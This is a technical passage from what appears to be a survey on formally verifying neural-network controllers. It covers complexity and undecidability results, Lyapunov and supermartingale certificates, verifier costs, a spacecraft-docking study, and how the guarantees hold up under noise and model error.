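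Mandal and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known algorithm for finding one or ruling it out takes exponential time in the worst case. The result applies to ReLU and similar networks with linear conditions on their inputs and outputs. It doesn't cover tanh policies or a pendulum, whose dynamics contain a sine, and a verifier has to approximate those functions. It also doesn't predict how long a particular network will take to verify, because solvers often discard large groups of activation patterns at once.

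### Deciding whether a certificate exists

Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, considers linear plants controlled by ReLU networks with rational weights. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether the goal is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that it is stable and every trajectory converges to it. A Lyapunov function exists exactly when the system has this property, so no algorithm can decide whether one exists either.

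The proof builds on an older result about systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a matrix and sat limits each coordinate to the interval [−1, 1]. Two ReLU units reproduce this limit exactly:

sat(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1.

A network with one hidden layer can therefore compute sat(Dx), and the problem is undecidable even for this network with the plant x⁺ = u.

Korda's method searches for a polynomial V and tries to write the decrease condition as an identity built from squares, which cannot be negative. Raising the degree of the polynomials gives the search more candidates. But undecidability implies that no formula can compute, from the plant and the weights, a degree that is always high enough, so a failed search doesn't show whether a higher degree would work. For exponentially stable loops that meet a further technical assumption, Korda proves that a polynomial V exists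 on any closed and bounded region.

### A bounded region and an excluded ball

Restricting the claim to a bounded region does not make it decidable. In the loop x⁺ = sat(Dx), every trajectory is inside the box [−1, 1]ⁿ after one step, so convergence from that box is equivalent to convergence from every starting state.

It is also impossible to decide, for every such loop and every ball around the goal, whether all trajectories from the box enter the ball. Suppose a program could. Near the goal, the loop is exactly x⁺ = Dx. If D has an eigenvalue with absolute value 1 or more, the goal is not asymptotically stable. Otherwise, the local Lyapunov equation from the section on exact convergence gives a ball from which every trajectory converges, and the program could decide whether all trajectories from the box enter it. Together, these two checks would decide asymptotic stability, which is impossible.

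Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable. Given a certificate, the verifier checks a single step. Without one, it can use N copies of the policy to check whether every trajectory from the box enters the ball within N steps. If every trajectory from a closed box eventually enters an open ball, then some N works for all of them, so a program that tries N = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually prove any true claim of this kind. But no algorithm can compute a limit on N in advance for every loop, and the program may run forever if the claim is false.

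The ball also leaves the check of a given certificate NP-complete, because a hard instance can lie anywhere else in the region.

### What each query contains

The table compares the verification queries for a sampled policy and includes one continuous-time barrier for contrast. It counts a margin as vanishing only if it vanishes for every possible certificate.

| Guarantee | Region to check | Policy copies per query | Vanishing margin? | Equality constraints | What a counterexample refutes |
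|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic stability | D except the goal | 1 | At the goal | V(0) = 0, and the goal is an equilibrium | This V |
| Asymptotic stability, M-step decrease | D except the goal | M | At the goal | Same | This V, M and weights |
| Practical stability | The set W ≤ c | 1 | No | None | This W and c |
| Ultimate bound | D outside the ball for decrease, the ball for exits | 1 | No | None | This V, ball or level ℓ |
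| Invariant set S | All of S | 1 | No | None | The invariance of S |
| Barrier, continuous time | The boundary B = 0 | 1 | No | B(x) = 0 | This B |
| Reach-while-avoid | States with V ≤ c outside the goal set | 1 | No | None | This V and γ |
| Reach-and-stay | Same, plus the inner set | 1 | No | None | This V, γ or inner set |
| Arrival at step k, without a certificate | The initial set | k | No | None | Arrival at step k |

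Where the table entry is "No", a margin can still be zero by accident, as it was for the interval [−0.4, 0.4] under x⁺ = g(x). The engineer can then create a margin by enlarging the set slightly, but no such adjustment creates one at the goal.

A one-step query with a neural certificate V contains one copy of the policy and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. Checking that a given box S is invariant is easier because it requires the policy but no copy of V. A failed invariance check is also more informative, because a state in S whose next state lies outside S proves that S is not invariant. When a Lyapunov condition fails at some state, another V may still work.

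The verifier α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that it stopped without finding a proof or a counterexample, so the result refutes neither the certificate nor the claim.

### A tolerance in place of a ball

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, handle the goal by relaxing the inequality instead of removing a ball. With x⁺ as the next state, their sample program checks

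V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶

on the square [−2, 2]². The goal satisfies this inequality, so the check can include it. But the result is no longer exact convergence. If trajectories stay in the square, V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶ makes the set V ≤ 10⁻⁵ invariant, and every trajectory approaches that set. For V(x) = ‖x‖², its radius is about 0.003. This is a residual set, and no separate exit condition is necessary because the inequality covers the states near the goal too.

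The term 0.1V(x) is essential. The tutorial first gives a simplified condition without it, V(x⁺) − V(x) < ε, but a system whose state never changes satisfies that condition for every positive ε.

For a policy that hovers far from the goal, a uniform tolerance gives a loose bound. On [−1, 1], the best inequality of this form for x⁺ = g(x) and V(x) = |x| is close to |g(x)| ≤ 0.42|x| + 0.38. This inequality limits the eventual distance to 0.38/0.58, or about 0.66, compared with 0.4 from the excluded ball and exit condition. The bound is looser because the tolerance must be large enough to cover the jump from x = 0.05, and the same tolerance then applies at every other state.

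### Why the number of states matters more than the ball

Removing a ball around the goal solves the numerical problem there, but almost all of the region remains to be verified. A ball of radius 0.1 occupies 0.8% of the square [−1, 1]² and 0.003% of the four-dimensional box [−1, 1]⁴.

A rough count shows how little the radius affects the work. When a policy converges to the goal, the decrease in V(x) = ‖x‖ is often proportional to the distance from the goal. A verifier's error on a box is roughly proportional to the box's width, so the boxes have to shrink in proportion to the distance. Suppose that boxes of width s/5 are small enough where the largest coordinate lies between s and 2s in absolute value. For n state variables, this shell takes

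20ⁿ − 10ⁿ

boxes, whatever s is. Without an excluded region there are infinitely many shells, and the check never ends. If the region extends to 1 and the check excludes a box of half-width 1/128, there are seven shells:

| State variables | Boxes per shell | Boxes for seven shells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 1.05 million |
| 8 | 25.5 billion | 179 billion |

Enlarging the half-width from 1/128 to 1/8 removes four of the seven shells. Going from two state variables to four multiplies the number of boxes by 500. Real verifiers split only the boxes they cannot resolve, so their counts differ, but the number of state variables still affects the count much more than the half-width does.

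According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The four-variable case then needs about a hundred batches or fewer, but the eight-variable case still needs millions.

Mixed-integer programs have a different bottleneck because they branch on the network's units instead of the state. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, reports that solve times grow exponentially with the number of layers and the number of units per layer, and that the complexity does not depend on the number of state variables. An engineer might therefore prefer this method for a small network with many states and box splitting for a large network with few states. However, a plant with more states often needs a larger network, which limits the choice.

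### The spacecraft-docking study

Mandal and colleagues tested the limits of a certificate search on a problem with four state variables. A spacecraft moving in two dimensions has to reach another spacecraft, and the state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, its thrusters push with up to 1 newton in each direction, and its speed limit falls as it approaches the other spacecraft. A linear model describes the orbital motion. The policy has two layers of 20 ReLU units and the certificate has two layers of 30.

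Not counting the units that limit the thrust, a one-step query therefore contains 40 policy units and 120 certificate units, so three quarters of the on–off choices come from the certificate. Proving arrival by copying the policy for every step would be harder still, because docking takes 50 steps or more on average, and 50 copies of this policy contain 2,000 units.

The policy was first trained by reinforcement learning, then retrained together with a certificate. Like Fossil, this second stage alternated between training and checking. Marabou was the verifier, and each attempt ran until it produced a proof or reached 12 hours.

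The certificates had to prove reach-while-avoid for a goal square 0.7 meters wide. A starting region written [−a, a] means that both position coordinates lie in that interval, and every position outside [−(a + 1), a + 1] counts as unsafe. Mandal and colleagues compared three kinds of certificate:

- A *plain* certificate has to learn all the conditions.
- A *filtered* certificate has the fixed value −10 on the goal set and 1.2 on the unsafe states. The unsafe-state condition then holds automatically, and the network has less to learn.
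- A *composed* certificate combines several filtered ones. Each new stage only has to bring the spacecraft into the region that the previous stage has already certified.

| Certificate | Starting region | Successful trials | Time for successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | [−1, 1] to [−5, 5] | 1 of 25, at [−1, 1] | under 12 hours |
| Filtered | [−2, 2] | 5 of 5 | 1.2–2.3 hours |
| Filtered | [−3, 3] | 2 of 5 | 1.0–2.7 hours |
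| Filtered | [−4, 4] and [−5, 5] | 0 of 10 | none |
| Composed, five stages | [−11, 11] | 5 of 5 for the last stage | 5.7–9.1 hours |

The fastest result took 5.7 hours, and the average was 7.7 hours. Both figures include only the fastest trial of each earlier stage. In the first stage, which covered [−3, 3], three of five trials failed, so an engineer who ran one trial at a time could lose 12 hours before one succeeded.

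These times also combine training and checking. The last stage took between 2.1 and 5.5 hours, with up to five rounds of further training and checking. The study shows that Marabou could handle queries of this size, but it does not give the time to check one finished certificate.

For a frozen policy, the retraining matters even more than the timing. Before retraining, a policy with two layers of 16 units docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but stayed safe in only 30% of them. A policy with two layers of 32 units stayed safe in only 5%. These policies were unsafe, so no certificate could have proved them safe. Retraining fixed the policy's behavior as well as helping the search for a certificate. The composed result also uses five policies and a supervising controller that switches between them.

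Composing certificates carries over to a single fixed policy. An engineer could leave the policy unchanged and train a separate V for each stage, using the region already certified as that stage's goal. Every query would still contain one copy of the policy, but the engineer could change only V after a failed check.

The proofs guarantee that the spacecraft reaches the goal square but not that it stays there. The square restricts only position, so a spacecraft drifting through it at about 0.2 meters per second counts as having arrived, even though it would cross the whole square in 3.5 seconds.

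### Proofs for policies that stay frozen

The numbers are harder to interpret for fixed policies, because published proofs use different plants, guarantees and methods. Many run times for branch and bound, including those of Long and colleagues in the previous section, come from policies trained together with their certificates. Dai and colleagues also trained the two together. They report that two runs on a two-dimensional quadrotor timed out after six hours, and they call scalability their biggest challenge.

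Schwan, Jones and Kuhn compare the network with a controller already proved stable, so they don't have to search for a certificate. They model a power converter as a linear system with two state variables, a current and a voltage. The reference controller uses model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. It still brings the state into a small invariant set around the target when the action is off by up to 0.1. They trained a network with two layers of 50 units to imitate this controller from 5,000 samples.

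A mixed-integer program then computed the largest difference between the two controllers' actions over the whole region. It was 0.073, which is below 0.1, so the network brings the state into the same invariant set. This formally proves that the state converges to a neighborhood of the goal under a fixed network, with a positive margin everywhere in the region.

They also applied an earlier criterion by Fabiani and Goulart to another plant with two state variables. Convergence to a neighborhood of the goal required a worst-case error below 0.1673. Exact convergence required an error below 0.0010 near the goal and a strict limit on how quickly the error changed from state to state. Large enough networks met the first requirement, but none met the requirements for exact convergence.

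Much of the weaker guarantee's apparent 167-fold advantage in that result came from the criterion. When Schwan, Jones and Kuhn checked directly that a Lyapunov function decreases, they proved exact convergence even for some small networks that had failed the test for convergence to a neighborhood. The networks' actions were close enough to the reference controller's that its optimal cost could serve as the Lyapunov function.

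They argue that computation times remain manageable, and compare them with a statistical method that took roughly 500 hours on a problem of similar size to reach only 99% confidence. However, their approach needs a reference controller that resembles the policy. A reinforcement-learning policy may find a different strategy, and its actions could then differ from the reference controller's by far more than the permitted error.

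Karg and Lucia's check itself needs no reference controller. Their example network has ten units, plus two that limit the action, so proving that the initial set is invariant takes 12 on–off variables. Proving that the state reaches the target set in six steps takes six copies of the network and therefore 72 on–off variables, and the solver has to run this larger query once for each of the target set's seven faces. They froze the policy only after adjusting its last layer.

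Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, avoids on–off variables. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) describe the activation functions with quadratic inequalities, as Calafiore and El Ghaoui do. They obtain ellipsoids inside the region of attraction for trained networks that control a pendulum and the sideways motion of a vehicle. Other functions also satisfy these inequalities, so the test can fail for a policy that does converge.

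Korda describes each ReLU exactly. For an input z, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

His examples have up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons in as many as 30 layers. The goal is easier to handle here than in a program that bounds boxes, because an identity between polynomials can hold at the goal with zero on both sides, although a numerical solver still returns the coefficients only approximately. The computation is demanding because the matrices are large. A general sum of squares of degree 4 in 100 variables needs a matrix with 5,151 rows.

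The results for fixed networks compare as follows:

| Work | Network | State variables | What the proof establishes | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karg and Lucia | 1 layer of 10 | 2 | Exact convergence | On–off variables, times the number of steps |
| Schwan, Jones and Kuhn | 2 layers of 50 | 2 | Convergence to a neighborhood | On–off variables |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | 2 layers of 100 | 8 | An invariant set, in 0.38 seconds | Bounds at the faces of a slanted box |
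| Korda | Several hundred neurons | Up to 50 | Global asymptotic stability | Size of the matrices |

The table does not rank the methods, because their results cover different policies and properties. The 0.38-second result does not apply to a sampled policy. Korda's conditions prove exact convergence from every starting state, so a policy that only hovers near the goal cannot satisfy them. Rober and colleagues analyze a given policy on a six-state system, but they prove that it avoids obstacles, not that it reaches the goal.

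None of these proofs excludes a ball around the goal or certifies an ultimate bound for a reinforcement-learning policy that hovers there. Existing verifiers can handle each part of such a query, but these proofs provide too little evidence to justify a prediction such as "four states and 200 units take an hour".

An engineer with such a policy can start by testing whether a box around the goal is invariant. For a policy the size of the docking controller, this test involves 40 units instead of 160. If the test fails, it returns a state from which the policy leaves the box in one step.

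## How much of each guarantee survives noise and model error?

A verifier proves its inequalities for the formula F that the engineer supplies, but no real plant follows F exactly. Wind pushes a drone off course, a sensor misreads an angle, or a motor is weaker than specified. If the engineer knows how large these errors can be, most of the weaker guarantees still hold after being weakened slightly further. Without such a limit, they become a different kind of guarantee.

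### Bounded disturbances

Let the closed loop be x⁺ = F(x, π(x)) + w, where the disturbance w can take any value with ‖w‖ ≤ w̄ at every step. The loop is *input-to-state stable* if, for every such sequence of disturbances,

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + κ(w̄).

The function β is the same decaying bound as in practical asymptotic stability. The function κ is increasing and zero at zero, so small disturbances cause only small permanent errors, and without disturbances the state converges to the goal. Input-to-state *practical* stability adds the constant d from practical asymptotic stability to the right-hand side.

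Suppose that |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| + w̄. Applying this inequality k times gives

|x(k)| ≤ 0.8ᵏ|x(0)| + (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹)w̄ ≤ 0.8ᵏ|x(0)| + 5w̄,

because the series adds up to at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. An error of 0.02 per step therefore yields a residual radius of 0.1. The bound is tight, since a constant push of 0.02 moves the resting point of x⁺ = 0.8x to exactly 0.1.

The unstable loop x⁺ = g(x) from the first section satisfies the practical version with κ(w̄) = 5w̄ and d = 0.4. The radius of its smallest symmetric invariant interval is the larger of 0.4 + w̄ and 5w̄, so an error of 0.02 increases the radius only from 0.4 to 0.42. Under a persistent disturbance, neither this loop nor the convergent one converges exactly. They differ only in the size of their residual sets, and the convergent loop has the smaller one.

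### How a margin absorbs model error

Model error can be treated as a disturbance. Suppose the real next state is always within e of the one the model predicts, and the certificate V differs between any two states by at most L times the distance between them. Then V is at most Le higher at the real next state than at the predicted one. If a verifier has proved that V falls by at least γ per step in the model, then V falls by at least γ − Le per step in reality, and the engineer doesn't have to run the verifier again.

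| Guarantee proved for the model | Effect of an error of up to e per step |
|---|---|
| Practical stability with W ≤ c | Holds if W is at most c − Le one step after any state in the set |
| Ultimate bound with level ℓ | Holds if γ > Le and ℓ + Le is below c, with ℓ + Le as the new level |
| Invariant set S | Holds if every predicted next state lies in S, at least e from its boundary |
| Reach-while-avoid | Holds if γ > Le, but the deadline grows from (c − m)/γ to (c − m)/(γ − Le) |
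| Exact convergence | Can hold only if the error shrinks to zero at the goal |

For x⁺ = g(x) with V(x) = |x| and the goal set [−0.1, 0.1], the margin γ was 0.02 and the deadline was 50 steps. An error of 0.01 per step halves the margin and doubles the deadline to 100 steps.

The last row follows because the margin shrinks to zero at the goal. For x⁺ = 0.8x, |x| falls by 0.2|x| per step, which exceeds e only where |x| > 5e, the same radius as before. If the excluded ball has a radius smaller than 5e, the property proved for the model may not hold for the plant.

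An invariant set checked without a margin can fail under the smallest error. For example, g maps the state 0.05 exactly to the boundary of [−0.4, 0.4], so an error of 0.001 can push it outside. The interval [−0.41, 0.41] remains invariant under errors of up to 0.01. The set 0.08 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.208, where all nonzero trajectories end up, also has no margin and must grow to 0.07 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.282 to tolerate an error of 0.01. The upper bound moves more than the lower one because g stretches differences by a factor of 6.4 near the set's lower edge.

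Exact convergence survives model errors that don't move the goal. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) let the plant's parameters vary within known limits, even during operation, but assume that the equilibrium stays fixed. Their policy adds a linear feedback to a neural network that outputs zero at the goal. They search for the largest Lipschitz bound such that every network within it stabilizes the plant for all permitted parameters. The guarantee would also cover a frozen network within the bound, although they train their own.

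For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the assumption permits error in the factor 1.2. With u = −0.4x, the loop converges to zero as long as the true factor is between −0.6 and 1.4. The theorem does not cover an unmodeled constant force, however small, because such a force moves the equilibrium.

In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) bound how far a neural-network control loop can deviate from a robust reference model, allowing for unmodeled dynamics and time delays. They apply the method to a robot arm and the Apollo lander. If the reference model settles at the goal, a bound on the largest deviation also bounds the final distance from the goal.

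### Noise without a limit

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so none of these worst-case bounds apply to it. Suppose that every step adds independent Gaussian noise to the state, and that the policy and the plant are continuous. Then for any bounded set there is a p > 0 such that, from any state in the set, the next step leaves the set with probability at least p. The probability of staying inside for N steps is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. Over an infinite run, the state therefore leaves every bounded set with probability 1, so no bounded set is invariant with certainty.

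The average of a certificate can still have a bound. Let E denote the average over the noise, and suppose that a nonnegative V satisfies

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ 0.8V(x) + 0.02 for every x.

The calculation for bounded disturbances then applies to the averages:

E[V(x(k))] ≤ 0.8ᵏV(x(0)) + 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.8ᵏV(x(0)) + 0.1.

The long-run mean of V is therefore at most 0.1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean m has probability at most m/c of being at least c. So once the initial term has become negligible, V has probability at most 0.1 of being 1 or more at any given time.

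This limits the risk at any one moment, not over the whole run. The loop x⁺ = √0.8 x + w, where w is Gaussian with variance 0.02, satisfies the condition exactly with V(x) = x². In the long run, V is at least 1 about 0.16% of the time, far below the 10% bound from Markov's inequality. Yet over an infinite run, V is at least 1 infinitely often with probability 1.

For a finite run of N steps, the quantity V(x(k)) + 0.02(N − k) never rises on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at m has probability at most m/c of ever reaching c. For a run that starts with V = 0, the probability that V reaches 1 within ten steps is at most 0.2. For 50 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

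A control loop is *bounded in probability* if, for every p > 0, there is a radius that the state exceeds with probability at most p at any given time. In *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Akbari, Nino and colleagues (2024) prove that the state is ultimately bounded in probability. Many earlier theorems assume that the noise disappears at the goal, which preserves the equilibrium, but Akbari and colleagues drop this assumption as unrealistic. They also bound the probability that the state leaves the region where their networks approximate the plant. The theorem does not carry over to frozen weights because the network weights keep updating during operation.

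### Arriving with a stated probability

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, verify arrival in a target set X_s. Their certificate is a *ranking supermartingale*, a continuous function V that is nonnegative everywhere and satisfies, for some ε > 0,

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside X_s.

This is the decrease condition for reaching a set, with the average next value in place of the actual one. It guarantees that the state reaches X_s with probability 1. The average arrival time is at most V(x(0))/ε, and the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x(0))/(εt). With V(x(0)) = 1 and ε = 0.01, arrival takes at most 100 steps on average, and the probability that it takes 1,000 or more is at most 10%.

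The theorem assumes a known plant and noise that is independent across steps and has a known distribution. Both the plant and the policy must be Lipschitz. The state must also remain in a closed and bounded region, so a plant with additive Gaussian noise meets this condition only if the model clips the state at the region's boundary.

Checking the condition is harder than in the deterministic case because no formula gives the average of a neural network over the noise, and sampling gives only an estimate. Lechner and colleagues divide the noise values into cells, bound V on each cell, and combine the results into an upper limit on the average. They do this at the points of a grid with spacing τ, where they require

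E[V(x⁺)] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the policy. The margin τK covers the states between grid points. A steep policy has a large L_π, so it needs a finer grid. For the plant 1.2x + u and the same V, the policy of the running example needs grid points about four times closer together than the policy u = −0.4x does.

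Lechner and colleagues applied the method to policies whose weights were fixed after training. The policies were networks with two layers of 128 ReLU units, trained by proximal policy optimization with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. They controlled a linear system with two state variables and a pendulum with noise on its angle and angular velocity. For both systems, Lechner and colleagues proved that the state reaches the set |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2 from anywhere in |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5. In simulations of the linear system, the policy brought the state to a single point only when there was no noise.

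They present the result as asymptotic stability of the set, which requires their further assumption that the state cannot leave X_s once inside. Without this assumption, the certificate proves only that the state reaches X_s. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) states the theorem in this weaker form and uses the same kind of certificate for Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which the next state is random and depends only on the current state and action.

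Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, add unsafe states and a required probability p. The state must reach the target and avoid the unsafe states on the way with a probability of at least p, with no time limit. They call their certificate a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a nonnegative V, the following conditions are sufficient:

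V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state,

V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state,

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside the target with V(x) < 1/(1 − p).

Until the state reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p), V is a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less. It therefore reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p, and otherwise the steady decrease in V brings the state to the target. With p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 at every unsafe state.

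The set where V < 1/(1 − p) acts as an invariant set until the system reaches the goal neighborhood. *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points* (2025) calls the general idea a *stochastic invariant*, a set with a limit on the probability that the system ever leaves it. Under additive Gaussian noise, this limit can be below 1 for a bounded set only because the run ends when the system reaches the neighborhood.

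Žikelić and colleagues say their method can verify a fixed policy, fine-tune one that fails, or train one from scratch, and they tested it on three tasks. A high p makes the certificate V steep, which requires a fine grid. For example, p = 0.9999 requires V to rise from 1 to 10,000. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) puts these certificates on a logarithmic scale, where the same rise is only from 0 to 9.2.

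### Returning to a set is not staying in it

Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, want to prove that the state eventually stays in X_s, even though noise can push it out after it arrives. Let Δ be the largest distance the state can move in one step and L the Lipschitz constant of V. For some positive M, ε and δ, they require that V is nonnegative and that

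E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε wherever V(x) ≥ M,

V(x) ≥ M + LΔ + δ for every x outside X_s.

The state reaches the inner set {V ≤ M} with probability 1. A single step out of that set raises V to at most M + LΔ, so the state is still in X_s. The state can then leave X_s only if V rises further, even though V decreases on average. By the supermartingale inequality, the probability that the state leaves X_s before returning to the inner set is at most (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ), which is below 1. Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that the state leaves X_s only finitely often.

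That conclusion does not follow, because the inequality limits the risk of one excursion and the state may make infinitely many. Consider

x⁺ = 0.9x + w, with w uniform on [−1, 1] and |x| ≤ 10.

With V(x) = |x|, M = 1.2, ε = 0.12, Δ = 2 and δ = 0.1, all the conditions hold for the set |x| < 3.3. But twelve consecutive disturbances above 0.9 carry any state beyond 3.3. Every block of twelve steps has the same positive chance of being such a run, so the state leaves the set infinitely often with probability 1. In the long run it spends about 1% of its time outside. Because the state keeps leaving, the paper's finite bound on the total time outside X_s also fails.

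The conditions do prove that the state keeps returning to the inner set. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) uses a related fact to prove arrival. Its proof requires only that V not rise on average outside an exempt set, rather than fall by a fixed amount, and the state still visits some sublevel set of V infinitely often. Each visit brings a minimum chance of reaching the goal, so arrival is certain in the long run. Such repeated visits undermine a proof that the state stays, however.

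A stricter certificate from 2016 does prove that the system eventually stays in X_s. It requires that V fall by at least ε on average at each step from outside X_s and not rise on average from inside, so the expected number of steps outside is at most V(x(0))/ε. Ansaripour and colleagues discuss this certificate but reject it because their grid check can prove only strict inequalities, and V cannot strictly decrease at its minimum.

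No certificate of the stricter kind exists for x⁺ = 0.9x + w if the target radius is below 10. The worst-case calculation gives a residual radius of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the state exceeds every smaller distance infinitely often. The set in which the state stays forever is no smaller when the noise is known to average to zero. An engineer who needs that guarantee can repeat the invariant-set check with the largest possible noise included.

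Ansaripour and colleagues trained policy and certificate together in their experiments, again for a linear system and a pendulum, which took 61 and 44 minutes respectively. The target sets covered about 97% and 98% of the two state spaces, and the pendulum's target includes states where the pendulum hangs almost straight down. The noise was bounded, so the state may well stay in these sets, but the certificates do not prove it. The paper also describes a version for a given Lipschitz policy but reports no experiment on one.

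Later work treats staying in the neighborhood as one of a broader class of long-run properties, called ω-regular properties. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives a sound proof rule for this class. For systems with countably many states, the rule is also complete for properties that hold with probability 1, so a certificate exists whenever such a property holds. A neural policy usually acts on a continuum of states, which the completeness theorem does not cover. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) addresses the same class with stated probabilities.

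### What a finite sample can guarantee

All these certificates require the distribution of the noise. An engineer who has only recorded runs must also account for the chance that those runs are unrepresentative. Suppose a frozen policy makes 3,000 independent runs of 1,000 steps from random starting states, and none goes beyond a radius r. The calculation used for sampled checks of a decrease condition then gives 95% confidence that another such run has a probability below 0.1% of going beyond r.

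The 0.1% is a probability over trajectories, which depend on the starting state and noise of the next run, while the 95% is a probability over which runs the engineer happened to record. More runs can improve both numbers, but they don't extend the guarantee past step 1,000 or to a plant that differs from the one tested. In an unknown MDP, a certificate fitted to sampled transitions would likewise need a confidence level for the sample, even if it guaranteed arrival with probability 1, because that probability is only over trajectories.

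Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, claim much more from finite data. From M trajectories of T steps, they state a minimum probability that the loop is mean square stable, meaning that E‖x(t)‖² tends to zero. The stated probability is over the data, while the average E is over trajectories. Let c(x) be the squared distance from the goal, capped at c̄, and let V lie between α₁c and α₂c. The theorem requires that the sampled average of

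V(x⁺) − V(x) + α₃c(x)

is at most −ε, and that ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)c̄/T^(1−γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly the distribution of states settles.

No data can meet both requirements, so the theorem never applies. When the differences V(x⁺) − V(x) are summed along a trajectory, every value of V cancels except the first and last, and the α₃ term is never negative. The sampled average is therefore at least −α₂c̄/T, so ε can be at most α₂c̄/T. The second requirement requires ε to be larger than this for every T.

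In their cart-pole experiment, ε = 10⁻⁴, c̄ = 1,000, α₃ = 0.005 and α₂ is at least 0.01, so meeting the second requirement takes trajectories of more than 150,000 steps. The training runs had 250 steps. In simulation, their policy did stabilize the cart-pole from several starting states, while one trained with the standard REINFORCE algorithm left the pole oscillating. These results are useful evidence about those runs. A repaired theorem would still exclude the loop x⁺ = 0.8x with Gaussian noise of constant variance, because E‖x(t)‖² does not tend to zero there.
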